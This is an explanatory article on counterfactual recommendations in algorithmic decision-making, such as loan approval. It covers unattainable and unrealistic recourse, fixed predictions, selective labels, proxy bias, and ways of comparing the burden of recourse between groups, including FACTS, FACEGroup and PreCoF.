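# What Unattainable or Unrealistic Counterfactual Recommendations Reveal about Model Bias and Gaps in Training Data

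## What is a counterfactual recommendation, and when is it unattainable or unrealistic?

Lenders, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide on applications. Such a model takes facts about a person, called features (income, age, number of credit cards and so on), and returns a decision. A counterfactual recommendation is a changed set of feature values that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, given to the person as advice. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using statements of this kind to explain automated decisions. In its example, a bank denies a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 who would have got it with £45,000. A separate algorithm, the generator, finds the £45,000 by searching for inputs that change the model's decision, so nobody has to describe how the model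 works internally.

Suppose a bank's model rejects a 58-year-old applicant who earns £30,000 a year, has £2,000 in savings and owes £9,000. Three generators each recommend a change that would lead the model to approve her. The first is to raise her savings to £4,500. The second is to be 48. The third is to have an income of £18,000 and debts of £70,000, a combination that nobody in the bank's records has.

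All three recommendations are then valid, meaning that entering the new values flips the decision. Anyone with access to the model can check this with a single query, but the result holds only for the current model and the values entered. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) warn in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* that a person can make every listed change and still fail because a feature not on the list has changed in the meantime.

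A recommendation is attainable if this person can reach it from her current situation, given the constraints on how features can change and a stated limit on effort. She can save £2,500, but she cannot become 48. She could also reach the low income and large debts by cutting her hours and borrowing from relatives, but that recommendation is unrealistic because it doesn't resemble cases that occur in the population. Researchers usually judge realism by closeness to the training data, the past cases from which the model learned. The advice to be 48 is realistic by that standard, since the bank may well have many customers of that age with her income, savings and debts.

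Realism matters to the applicant because, as Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) point out in *FACE*, models tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially close to the line between approval and refusal. Someone who follows advice into such a region may get the loan and then default on it. They also show that a recommended outcome must be reachable as well as realistic. In their illustration, one candidate counterfactual lies among many real cases and fairly near the applicant, but no chain of similar cases connects the two. They prefer a more distant candidate that such a chain does reach. They give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double his salary. People with that salary exist, but he may need to acquire new skills before he can join them.

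Terminology varies widely between papers. Poyiadzi and colleagues use "feasible" for both the recommended end state and the path to it. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, reserve it for changes that respect the limits on each feature and the known causal links. They treat realism, which they call plausibility, as desirable but separate from feasibility. By their definition, the advice to earn less and borrow more could count as feasible.

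### Searching for the nearest approval

Most generators solve some version of one problem: among all the inputs that the model would approve, find the one nearest to the person's own. It helps to picture each applicant as a point in a space with one axis for each feature. The model divides this space into a region of approvals and a region of refusals, and the surface between them is the decision boundary. The nearest approval usually lies on that boundary or just across it. Wachter and colleagues write the search as

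min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's current values, x′ is a candidate set of new values, f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate, and y′ is the score she needs. The squared term penalises candidates that miss the target score, and d(x, x′) penalises candidates far from her current values. The generator solves for x′, raises the weight λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

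Distance needs a common unit for pounds, years and credit cards. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between people's values and the middle value, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose the median absolute deviation (MAD) is £2,000 for savings and £8,000 for income. Dividing each change by its MAD gives 1.25 for an extra £2,500 in savings and about 1.9 for an extra £15,000 of income, so the generator selects the change in savings. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the advice short.

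The choice of distance can determine whether a counterfactual makes sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −1.0, although race is coded only as 0 or 1 in the data. The researchers then forced race to take one of those two values. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search now returned a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends around 4. For another student, whose prediction had to fall to reach the average, it returned a grade average of −1.6. With the MAD-weighted distance, the first student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. The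 network was the same throughout, so the 8.4 resulted from the researchers' choice of distance.

In a later experiment on diabetes risk, they also kept each variable within the range seen in the training data. This limit rules out a grade average of 8.4, but not the income of £18,000 with debts of £70,000, because each figure is ordinary and only the combination is unseen.

Distance compares numbers, whereas cost is meant to capture effort. Ustun and colleagues put the problem in these terms:

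minimise cost(a; x)  subject to  f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a list of changes to the applicant's features, +1 is the favourable decision, and A(x) is her action set, which contains all the changes that the constraints allow her to make. One of their cost functions measures how many percentiles each feature moves within the population and takes the largest move. A minimum cost of 0.25 means that she must shift at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more to get the favourable decision. Another cost function assigns a higher cost to moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income than from the 50th to the 55th. Both treat a percentile of savings as being as hard to gain as a percentile of income unless an expert supplies better weights. This strong assumption matters because auditors use the same costs to compare groups.

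### Constraints on change

The action set is only as good as the constraints that define it. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) catalogue the main kinds of constraint in *Prediction without Preclusion*. The table follows their list, and its credit card example comes from Ustun and colleagues.

| Kind of constraint | Example | A recommendation that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable feature | The number of dependants stays as it is | Have one child fewer |
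| Change in one direction only | A person can gain a doctorate but not lose it | Go from a doctorate to none |
| Whole numbers | People hold 0, 1, 2 or more credit cards | Go from 5 cards to 0.5 |
| Category encoding | "Married" and "single" are separate yes/no columns, and exactly one must be yes | Be both married and single |
| Logical link | Someone without a job works no hours | Be unemployed and work 40 hours a week |
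| Causal link | A longer account history comes with a higher age | Add two years of history and stay 58 |

Rules that link features are easy to overlook because each change looks harmless on its own. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, give the medical example of advice to gain weight and lower one's body mass index, which is calculated from weight. Causal links between features can also cancel the benefit of a recommended change. If the bank's model gives higher scores for long account histories but lower scores to anyone over 60, a 58-year-old applicant who waits for a longer history may lose as much from ageing as she gains from the wait.

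Some constraints apply to everyone, such as those set by physics or by how a database stores categories. Others depend on the person, or on what a lender can appropriately suggest. For example, people can marry, but Ustun and colleagues name marital status as a feature that nobody should treat as changeable.

Together, the constraints determine a person's reachable set, which is every combination of feature values they can reach. Kothari and colleagues give the example of a model with two yes/no features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change from no to yes but not back. A younger first-time applicant can reach all four combinations. An older person who has applied before can reach only the combination they already have, so if the model rejects it, nothing they do will change the result. This is called a fixed prediction, a decision that stays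 the same across the whole reachable set.

### Four symptoms

Recommendations go wrong in four ways that an observer can see without knowing the cause.

When the generator returns no recommendation, the result doesn't show whether the person's prediction is fixed, meaning that no attainable change would alter it, or whether the generator missed an attainable change that would. Kothari and colleagues call the second case a blindspot.

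A counterfactual generator may return an impossible recommendation, such as changing one's age to 48 or holding half a credit card. Kothari and colleagues call such an output a loophole, because it violates constraints that the search did not enforce. The person may still have an attainable option that the generator did not report.

It may return an unrealistic recommendation, such as one that pairs £18,000 with £70,000. Such a recommendation may meet every constraint, and the problem appears only when it is compared with the cases in the data.

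A recommendation may also demand too large a change. Ustun and colleagues give the example of a model that requires someone to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million. Whoever runs the analysis decides how large a change is too large, and that decision also affects how many people are counted as having no recommendation. Ustun and colleagues show that if features had no upper or lower limits, a linear model (one that adds up weighted features) would offer everybody some route to approval, provided that people could change at least one feature that affects the result. With a strict limit on income, the person earning $50,000 has no recommendation, while a loose limit gives them an absurdly demanding one. Ustun and colleagues favour loose limits because extreme changes are easy to spot in an audit. That seems right, but a count of people who have a recommendation is then hard to interpret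 unless it is reported with the limits and the size of the changes required.

Advice that fails in one of these ways may still be a good explanation. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a 65-year-old who is refused by a bank mainly because of his age. He cannot act on "If you were 5 to 10 years younger", but it correctly explains the decision and could give him grounds to contest it. He could work towards "If you had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income", but that statement hides the role of age. They conclude that explanations should put understanding before recourse (a person's ability to get the favourable decision by making changes open to them). Defenders of recourse reply that people need to know what to do next to plan their lives. A bank could send both statements, but it would have to compute them separately, because the nearest counterfactual is often not the nearest attainable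 one.

None of the main laws on explaining refusals requires attainable advice. In the United States, lenders must disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit. But under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so a notice may just read "length of residence". The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used and up to four or five key factors behind it. The CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty to give reasons remains because it rests on the regulation. In the European Union, Wachter and colleagues found in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave little support to advice about future decisions. The EU's highest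 court has since moved closer to counterfactuals in case C-203/22, about an Austrian customer who failed an automated credit check for a phone contract of €10 a month. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer can demand an account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and it "could in particular be appropriate" to say how far different data would have changed the result. Telling the customer that they would have passed if they were ten years younger would seem to satisfy that. The AI Act, in the European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), grants people "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role and of the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't mention attainable changes either. The Act's general start date, in the European Union's *Article 113* as amended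 this year, was 2 August 2026, and the summary *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists no change to Article 86. But the amendment postponed the rules that classify most such systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, so it is unclear how much a loan applicant can claim under Article 86 before then.

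## How can a biased model or missing data produce such recommendations?

Even when the generator works perfectly, a biased model or a dataset with missing cases can lead to impossible or drastic recommendations, or to none at all. The cause may be the features the model relies on, a decision boundary that is stricter for one group than for another, too few favourable examples from a group, or earlier decisions that determined whose outcomes were recorded.

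### Features that people cannot change

A person can get approved only by changing features that the model uses, and Ustun and colleagues found that routine tuning can remove the features people are able to change. They trained credit models on data about 30,000 people, with a penalty that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero. Raising the penalty hardly changed the error rate, but it left the models with fewer features that people could act on. Everyone had some route to approval when the penalty was small, but larger penalties left some people with none and raised the median change that the rest needed from 20 to 39 percentiles.

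To find the feature responsible, Ustun and colleagues ran the audit once with a suspect feature fixed and once with it free to change. They traced the missing routes to a feature that records whether a person has ever defaulted on a loan. Because nobody can undo a past default, they suggest replacing this feature with one that covers only recent defaults, which changes with time.

Age and sex can make a favourable decision impossible in the same way. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined Pennsylvania's sentencing risk instrument, a points system with 37 features that rates offenders with fewer than 5 points as low-risk. They held age and sex fixed and let everything else change, including the criminal record, as long as the result was logically consistent. They still found two confined regions, parts of the feature space in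 which everyone has a fixed prediction. For example, men aged 21 to 25 cannot get a low-risk rating even with the lightest possible record. They call this discrimination but leave it to others to judge whether criminal justice should allow it.

Neither case shows that the predictions are inaccurate. Ustun and colleagues construct an example in which every feature is either yes or no, and only people with a yes on every feature are more likely than not to repay. The best possible classifier then refuses anyone with a no on a feature they cannot change, whatever else they change.

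### A stricter boundary for one group

A model may also require more of one group than of another with the same prospects. The clearest sign is a recommendation to belong to the other group. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, searched for such recommendations. They trained random forests (models that combine the votes of many decision trees) on public datasets, took the people with unfavourable predictions, and changed only the protected attribute. In data on law students, 45 non-white people would have been predicted to pass the bar if they had been white, and 3 white people would have been if they had not been white. In US census data, 13 women would have been predicted to have a high income if they had been men, and one man would have been if he had been a woman. The counts are small, and nobody could act on these recommendations, but each is direct evidence of bias in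 the model that produced it, because the prediction differed between two otherwise identical people.

A model trained without the protected attribute can still be biased, because other features can act as proxies for it. To find these proxies, Goethals and colleagues retrained each model without the attribute and changed the remaining features one at a time. For each feature, they calculated how often the change reversed an unfavourable prediction in the protected group, and subtracted the same rate for everyone else. For each of four datasets, the table gives the feature with the largest difference, and the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions, in percentage points.

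| Data | Group with the lower rate | Feature found | Gap with all features | Gap without the protected attribute | Gap without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Women | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Young offenders in Catalonia | Foreigners | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Student grades | Girls | School | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Law students | Non-white students | Admission test score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

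In the Catalonia data, national group was plainly a proxy for being foreign, and the gap almost disappeared without it. In the census data the gap stayed, probably because the model could still use relationship status, in which only men have the value "husband". In the student data, girls had higher average grades than boys (12.25 against 11.41), but the model predicted failure for them more often because more of them attended the school with lower grades. The direct bias favored girls, since three boys would have got a better prediction as girls. Deleting sex therefore removed a small advantage for girls and left their disadvantage from the school they attended.

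A feature found by this search may still be legitimate. An admission test, for example, may measure something relevant to passing the bar, or it may itself be biased, and the recommendations cannot show which.

### Too few favourable examples

A model trained to make few errors tends to approve the kinds of people who mostly repaid in the training data. If the data include hardly anyone from some group who repaid, the model may not approve any profile close to those of the group's members. The nearest profile it does approve is then typical of other kinds of people, so the recommendation is either a very large change or a combination of values unusual for the group.

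Ustun and colleagues tested this by training one model on 112,500 credit records and another on the same records minus the 14,380 that belonged to people under 35. They set both models to approve 10% of applicants and used the same constraints and costs for both. Among young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. Costs for other ages changed much less. For one 28-year-old, the number of different ways to get approval fell from four to one. Only the training records differed, so this is good evidence that a data gap can cause drastic recommendations. The gap was extreme, though, because real datasets usually contain some young borrowers.

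Records can also be wrong. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) imagine a group of 100 people, of whom 70 achieve the good outcome. If the records list 40% of those successes as failures, they show 42 successes and 58 failures, and the model that best fits them rejects all 100 people.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A lender's own past decisions often cause the shortage. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, and a court sees how a defendant behaves on bail only if a judge grants it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Chien and colleagues give the example of redlining in the United States, where lenders refused people from certain neighbourhoods, often near predominantly Black areas. Lenders therefore had no data on whether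 those people would have repaid.

In a simulation, a lender starts with records that contain no repayers from a group making up 15% of the population. In each of 12 periods, it receives 100 new applicants, approves those whose predicted chance of repaying is above 50%, adds their outcomes to its records and retrains the model. In one version of the simulation, the lender approved nobody from the group in any period, while a lender that started with complete records approved 58.6% of the group's applicants. Retraining didn't help because the lender never lent to the people whose repayments would have corrected the model.

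The lender could not have noticed this from its own figures. Chien and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter. Among the people it had approved, the lender with the gap scored 0.795, slightly better than the 0.779 of the lender without it. Across the whole population, the lender with the gap scored 0.671 and the other scored 0.777. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests on approved applicants misstate a lending model's fairness as well as its accuracy. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) treats comparing groups only among accepted people as the naive approach.

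Lenders have a workaround called reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in the missing outcomes of refused applicants, for instance by extrapolating from approved ones. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how closely the refused applicants resemble the approved ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data include every factor behind the past decisions. One such correction gives extra weight to the few approved members of a group, which is impossible if the lender approved none.

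### Three diagnoses for the same 42 refusals

The numbers in Kothari and colleagues' example with two features, previous application and age of 60 or over, help to tell these situations apart. A bank has records of 150 loans, of which 60 defaulted and 90 were repaid.

| Applicant | Defaults | Repayments | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First application, under 60 | 10 | 25 | Approve |
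| First application, 60 or over | 11 | 25 | Approve |
| Reapplicant, under 60 | 12 | 25 | Approve |
| Reapplicant, 60 or over | 27 | 15 | Refuse |

The most accurate classifier predicts the majority outcome in each row. It makes 48 mistakes, whereas approving everyone would result in 60. But neither feature can change back, so the 42 people in the last row, 15 of whom repaid, cannot change their predictions.

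The arithmetic from here on extends Kothari and colleagues' example. Thirteen more repayments in the last row, with no more defaults, would make it 28 repayments against 27 defaults and reverse the most accurate decision. Correcting seven repayments wrongly entered as defaults would also reverse it, by making the count 22 against 20. If the bank had turned away 65 other older reapplicants, and 60% of them would have repaid, their records would add 39 repayments and 26 defaults, again just enough to reverse the decision. In each of these cases, the 42 refusals result from a data gap or faulty records.

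Suppose instead that the records are right and about 36% of older reapplicants repay. Ten times as many records would show roughly 270 defaults and 150 repayments, and the decision would stay the same. The model is as accurate as its two features allow, yet it still leaves 42 people with no way to get approved. More records of the same kind cannot help them, but a new feature that separates the 15 repayers from the 27 defaulters might.

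The model would be biased if the last row did contain 28 repayments and 27 defaults, and it refused those people while approving a younger group with the same record. The fault would then lie in the model's boundary, since the data already support approval. A model that refuses people partly for being 60 could also reasonably be called biased, however accurate it is, and may also count as biased in law. But that objection is to the use of age, so better data would not resolve it.

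Kothari and colleagues also prove a result that links fixed predictions to the number of repayers on record. A model f must offer a person some route to approval if

FNR(f) < (repayers in the person's reachable set) / (all repayers in the data)

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of repayers whom the model refuses. If the model refuses fewer repayers than a person's reachable set contains, it must approve at least one repayer in that set, which guarantees the person a route to approval by becoming like that repayer. For a first-time applicant under 60, the reachable set contains all 90 repayers, so any model that approves at least one repayer gives them a route. For an older reapplicant, it contains 15 of the 90, or 16.7%. The most accurate model refuses exactly those 15, so its FNR is also 16.7% and the guarantee just fails. With 13 more repayers in the reachable set, the share would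 be 28 of 103, or 27%. Having fewer recorded repayers within reach weakens the guarantee, although a person may still have a route when it fails.

Once the bank uses this model, it will stop lending to older reapplicants, so it will never see the 13 repayments that might change the decision. Kothari and colleagues note that people with fixed predictions cannot produce the records that would show they are creditworthy. Refusing applicants because of two features they cannot change thus creates a selective labels problem, and the bank can no longer use new loans to check whether its 36% estimate is right.

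### What a concentration in one group proves

If an auditor finds that a model gives women drastic or impossible recommendations more often than men, bias or a data gap becomes more likely, but the finding doesn't prove either. As an example with made-up numbers, if 30% of credit models have a serious bias or gap, and 80% of those models show this pattern compared with 40% of the other models, then finding the pattern raises the probability of a bias or gap from 30% to 46%. If a second check then finds evidence that is five times as likely with a bias or gap as without one, the probability rises to 81%.

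Sound models can show the pattern because groups differ in ways the model did not create. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) traces group gaps in the cost of recourse to differences in acceptance rates, the effort a change takes, and where refused people start. Effort and starting points can differ even when a model applies one accurate rule to everybody. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) describes a model whose predictions count as fair although the refused members of one group are much further from the decision boundary than those of the other. A badly designed counterfactual generator can also produce a gap by itself.

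Ustun and colleagues studied a model trained on 1,000 German credit records without sex as a feature. They found that the changes needed to get a favorable prediction differed in difficulty for men and women, even among people with the same outcome and similar predicted risk. The difference could come from a proxy for sex or from noise. Goethals and colleagues left the same dataset out of their study because it contains too few people with bad outcomes to support conclusions about each group.

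An auditor therefore needs a further fact, and each cause predicts a different one.

| Suspected cause | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| Features that people cannot change | Routes to approval appear when the audit treats the suspect feature as changeable |
| Stricter boundary, direct | Changing only the protected attribute reverses decisions, mostly in one group's favour |
| Stricter boundary, through a proxy | One feature reverses far more refusals in one group, and members of that group who only just get approval repay more often than others who only just get it |
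| Too few favourable examples | The training data contain few repayers who resemble the refused people, and adding some brings the nearest approval closer |
| Selective labels | The missing outcomes belong to people whom earlier decisions excluded, and when the lender approves a few of them anyway, they repay more often than the model predicted |

Some of these checks need only the model, while others need the training data. For example, *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (2024) searches for individual training records that widen the gap between two groups in how much effort their recommendations require. The check for selective labels is the most expensive because someone has to lend money to people the model would refuse.

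More than one of these facts may hold, because one cause can lead to another. In a further simulation by Chien and colleagues, the lender starts with representative data but changes its approval rule once, in the first period, and then refuses everyone in one group. It therefore collects no outcomes from them and keeps refusing them after every retraining. An auditor in the last period would find a data gap, though a policy change originally caused it.

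## How is the difficulty of recommendations compared between groups?

An auditor who suspects that a model gives one group harder recommendations than another needs a number for each group. The usual one is burden, the average cost of recourse for the group's refused members:

Burden(g) = (1/n) · Σ cost(x)

The sum runs over the n members of group g whom the model refuses, and cost(x) is the difficulty of the easiest change that would get person x approved. If the easiest changes for three refused women have difficulties of 1, 2 and 6, their burden is the average, 3.

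The comparison goes back to Ustun and colleagues, who averaged the difficulty of recommendations over everyone a model refuses. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, took this average for each group separately and called it burden. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and found a higher burden for Black people and people recorded as "Other" than for the remaining racial groups. This result calls for some caution because they report 99.2% accuracy on data where Goethals and colleagues reached 86%. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, used the gap between two groups' averages as a measure of unfairness and proposed training models to keep it small.

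These papers define cost(x) differently, so the burdens they report are not comparable. Ustun and colleagues measure changes in percentiles and allow only changes in the person's action set. Sharma and colleagues combine changes in numerical features with the share of categories that change. They look for the nearest case the model would approve with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random approved cases and repeatedly keeps, alters and recombines those closest to the applicant. This search can miss the nearest case and so overstate the burden. Gupta and colleagues measure the distance to the decision boundary without using an action set, so the shortest route may require changing someone's age.

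A model can approve two groups at the same rate and still leave one of them with a much higher burden. Van Rosmalen, van der Steen and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Bursting the Burden Bubble* with a constructed dataset in which a model approved half of each group, but the burden was 11.6 in one and 4.65 in the other. In another constructed dataset, the group with the lower approval rate (57% against 67%) also had the lower burden (3.3 against 11.0), so which group was worse off depended on the measure. On real credit card records from Taiwan, a model trained without data on sex approved 96.7% of women and 94.8% of men, yet the burden was 1.38 for women and 0.94 for men. This last result is weak because, at those approval rates, the sample of 1,000 people contained at most 52 refusals, and they say the difference might be a measurement error.

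Burden also depends on whom the model refuses. If the bank approved the woman whose change costs 1, the burden would rise from 3 to 4, because it would be averaged over only the other two, although nobody would be worse off. *CounterFair*, by Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues, uses a version without this flaw. It adds up the costs for the people the model wrongly refuses and divides by the number of people in the group with a good outcome, whether refused or not. If the three women are among ten people in their group who would repay, the approval lowers this measure from 0.9 to 0.8. But the measure relies on recorded outcomes, which are often missing for the people a lender used to refuse.

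### What an average hides

*Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) uses an example of ten imaginary employees to show how burden can mislead. A company uses a model to select people for promotion, based on how efficiently they complete projects and how much their contracts are worth. The model turns down five employees from each of two racial groups, here called A and B. The burden is 2.0 in group A and 2.2 in group B, so group B seems worse off.

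However, four of the five people in group B need a change that costs 2 or less, and the fifth needs one that costs 6. Without that person, group B's burden would be 1.25. Suppose that a change costing more than 2 is unrealistic, for example because it would take too long. Then 60% of group A and 80% of group B can get promoted, so group A is worse off.

Averages are even more problematic when someone has no recourse at all, which takes a separate proof to establish. The auditor can assign that person a very large difficulty value, but the choice of value then largely determines the result. The auditor can also leave the person out, but this can hide a worsening of the model. If the employee who needs 6 lost their only route to promotion, leaving them out would lower group B's burden from 2.2 to 1.25.

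Kavouras and colleagues therefore look at the whole curve of success against cost, which shows the share of a group that can succeed within each budget. They define several kinds of fairness, most of which compare the two groups' curves. The table applies these definitions to the ten employees.

| Definition | What must be equal in both groups | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | The share who can succeed at any cost | 100% and 100% |
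| Equal effectiveness within budget | The share who can succeed within a chosen budget | 60% and 80% for a budget of 2 |
| Equal cost of effectiveness | The lowest budget at which a chosen share can succeed | For a share of 80%, more than 2 in A and at most 2 in B |
| Fair effectiveness-cost trade-off | The whole curve | The curves are at least 20 points apart somewhere |
| Equal conditional mean recourse | The average cost among people who can succeed | 2.0 and 2.2 |
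| Equal choice for recourse | The number of actions that each help a chosen share | Depends on which actions the auditor lists |

The same model is fair, unfair to group A or unfair to group B, depending on the definition, so an auditor who picks the definition after seeing the results can support almost any conclusion.

### How FACTS searches for unfair subgroups

A model may treat men and women similarly overall but very differently within, say, one occupation. Kavouras and colleagues' method, FACTS, looks for such subgroups in four steps:

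1. An algorithm lists the combinations of feature values that at least 1% of the refused men share, and does the same for the refused women. FACTS keeps the combinations on both lists, such as "full-time, married, clerical job". Each one defines a subgroup.
2. The same algorithm lists combinations that are common among people whom the model approves. These become the candidate actions, because they are values that a refused person could aim for.
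3. For each subgroup, FACTS tries every action that changes only features named in the subgroup's description. It records the share of the men and the share of the women whose decision the action reverses.
4. FACTS scores each subgroup under each definition of fairness and ranks them from most to least unfair.

Everyone in a subgroup starts with the same values for the features that an action changes, so the action is equally difficult for all of them. If the auditor misjudges that difficulty, the error affects men and women equally. This is an advantage over burden, where the same error can affect one group more than the other.

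FACTS can let each person choose their own easiest action, or it can apply one action to the whole subgroup. The second approach suits an employer or a government planning a single measure for many people. In the promotion example, Kavouras and colleagues describe a subgroup where promotion is equally difficult for both races when people choose their own actions. Yet a productivity training course would get two thirds of one race promoted and none of the other, whose members need more valuable contracts.

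### The audit of the census data

Kavouras and colleagues ran FACTS on a logistic regression trained on the Adult dataset, the US census data that most of these papers use. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, which is only a stand-in for a real decision such as whether to approve a loan.

Among married people with full-time clerical jobs, moving into management and working overtime reverses the prediction for 72% of the men. No action reverses it for 70% or more of the women. FACTS reports that the women have no recourse and gives the subgroup an unfairness score of infinity.

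The infinite score comes from a 70% threshold. Under equal cost of effectiveness, FACTS looks for the lowest-cost action that helps at least 70% of each sex. If no action does, it treats the cost as infinite, which makes the gap between the sexes infinite too. The score would be the same whether the best action helped 69% of the women or none of them. Kavouras and colleagues say they chose both this threshold and a lower one of 30% arbitrarily.

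The score also depends on how the subgroup is described. When the description adds that people are white and work in the private sector, FACTS finds an action that helps 74.5% of the women (going into management, working overtime and becoming self-employed), and the score drops from infinity to 2. This is partly because the broader description doesn't mention the type of employer, so FACTS could not recommend self-employment for that group. "No recourse" in this audit means that no single permitted action helps enough women, but many individual women may still have a way to reverse their prediction.

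The threshold can also disadvantage men. Among white people aged 41 to 50 who have never married and live outside a family, getting married reverses the prediction for 70.49% of the women, while no action reverses it for at least 70% of the men. FACTS again reports infinite unfairness, this time against men, although the gap in equal effectiveness is 11 percentage points.

Getting married is also doubtful advice, but FACTS gives it a difficulty weight of 5, compared with 4 for changing occupation. For saleswomen aged 41 to 50, the listed actions include being over 50, because FACTS allows age to rise but not fall. These actions are still useful for diagnosis, because if marriage alone reverses most predictions in a subgroup, the model must rely heavily on family status.

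The ranking covers more than 10,000 subgroups, some of which contain only about 1% of the refused people of either sex, so a few comparisons will look extreme by chance. Kavouras and colleagues provide a statistical test for the gap between two curves, but it is designed for one comparison at a time. It would be safest to treat the top-ranked subgroups as leads and check them on new data.

### What FACEGroup adds

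FACTS takes its target values from people whom the model approves, and does not check whether members of the subgroup could reach those values in small steps. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) adds this check by building on FACE, the earlier method that follows chains of similar cases. It links one real case to another if the change between them is small and obeys constraints such as keeping race fixed and never lowering age. A recommendation is feasible for a person if a chain of links leads from their case to an approved one.

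They then choose a small number of approved cases, k, to serve as shared recommendations for a whole group, and measure coverage:

coverage = (refused members who can reach at least one of the k cases) / (all refused members)

An auditor can use this to find how many different recommendations a group needs, or the cost of reaching a given share of its members. Fragkathoulas and colleagues did so for a model trained on the census data. Five recommendations covered 97.5% of the men and 93.9% of the women. Nine covered all the women but only 99.1% of the men, who needed twelve for full coverage. Costs were nearly equal for the two sexes until coverage reached 75%, and were higher for men at full coverage. As with the employee whose change has a cost of 6, a few people in unusual positions determine which group appears worse off.

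Before this audit, Fragkathoulas and colleagues removed everyone who had no feasible recommendation. "Full coverage" therefore excludes the people with the most serious problem, and the results would not show whether more of them were women. The number of people removed also depends on the largest change a link may span, since a lower limit isolates more cases. The researchers chose the lowest limit that left few cases isolated.

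Still, requiring feasible links rules out many recommendations. Fragkathoulas and colleagues checked the recommendations that two earlier group methods produced on the census data. With all constraints in force, only 15.7% of one method's recommendations and 0.24% of the other's had a feasible link to any real case. FACEGroup scores 100% on this check by design, because it chooses only from linked cases.

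### Which features the recommendations change

Burden and coverage measure how hard recommendations are, but they don't identify the features responsible. PreCoF, the method by which Goethals and colleagues found proxies such as school and national group, ignores cost and looks at what the recommendations change. They call bias explicit when it acts through the protected attribute itself, and implicit when it acts through proxies. Their score for a possible proxy j, in a model trained without the protected attribute, is:

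PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, everyone else)

CoF(j, group) is the share of the group's refused members whose decision can be reversed by a change in feature j alone.

Their toy example has five boys and five girls. A model predicts that pupils will fail if they attend School 2 or have a low IQ, which applies to four girls and three boys. All four girls would pass if they attended School 1, but only one of the three boys would, so school scores 67 points (100% − 33%). IQ scores −33 points because raising it would let one of the boys pass but none of the girls. Hobby is the feature most closely correlated with sex, but it scores zero because the model doesn't use it.

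Burden would give the opposite result here. If every changed feature counts as 1, the girls' burden is 1 because each girl needs one change. One of the boys needs both a different school and a higher IQ, which raises the boys' burden to 1.33. An auditor who looked only at burden would conclude that the model is harder on boys, although it fails more girls and does so because of their school.

PreCoF deliberately accepts recommendations that are unattainable or unrealistic. Goethals and colleagues imagine hiring data in which all the men are tall and all the women are short. Requiring realistic recommendations would exclude "be taller" for women, the recommendation that exposes height as a proxy for gender. PreCoF also tries a fixed list of values for every feature, so a company cannot hide bias by choosing which recommendations its generator returns.

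The main weakness is that PreCoF changes one feature at a time. People far from the decision boundary often need several changes, so PreCoF doesn't count them. In the data on law students, changing any feature except the admission test score reversed refusals more often for white students, because the white students the model refused were closer to the boundary. When a group's PreCoF scores are low for nearly every feature, the auditor should check whether its burden is high.

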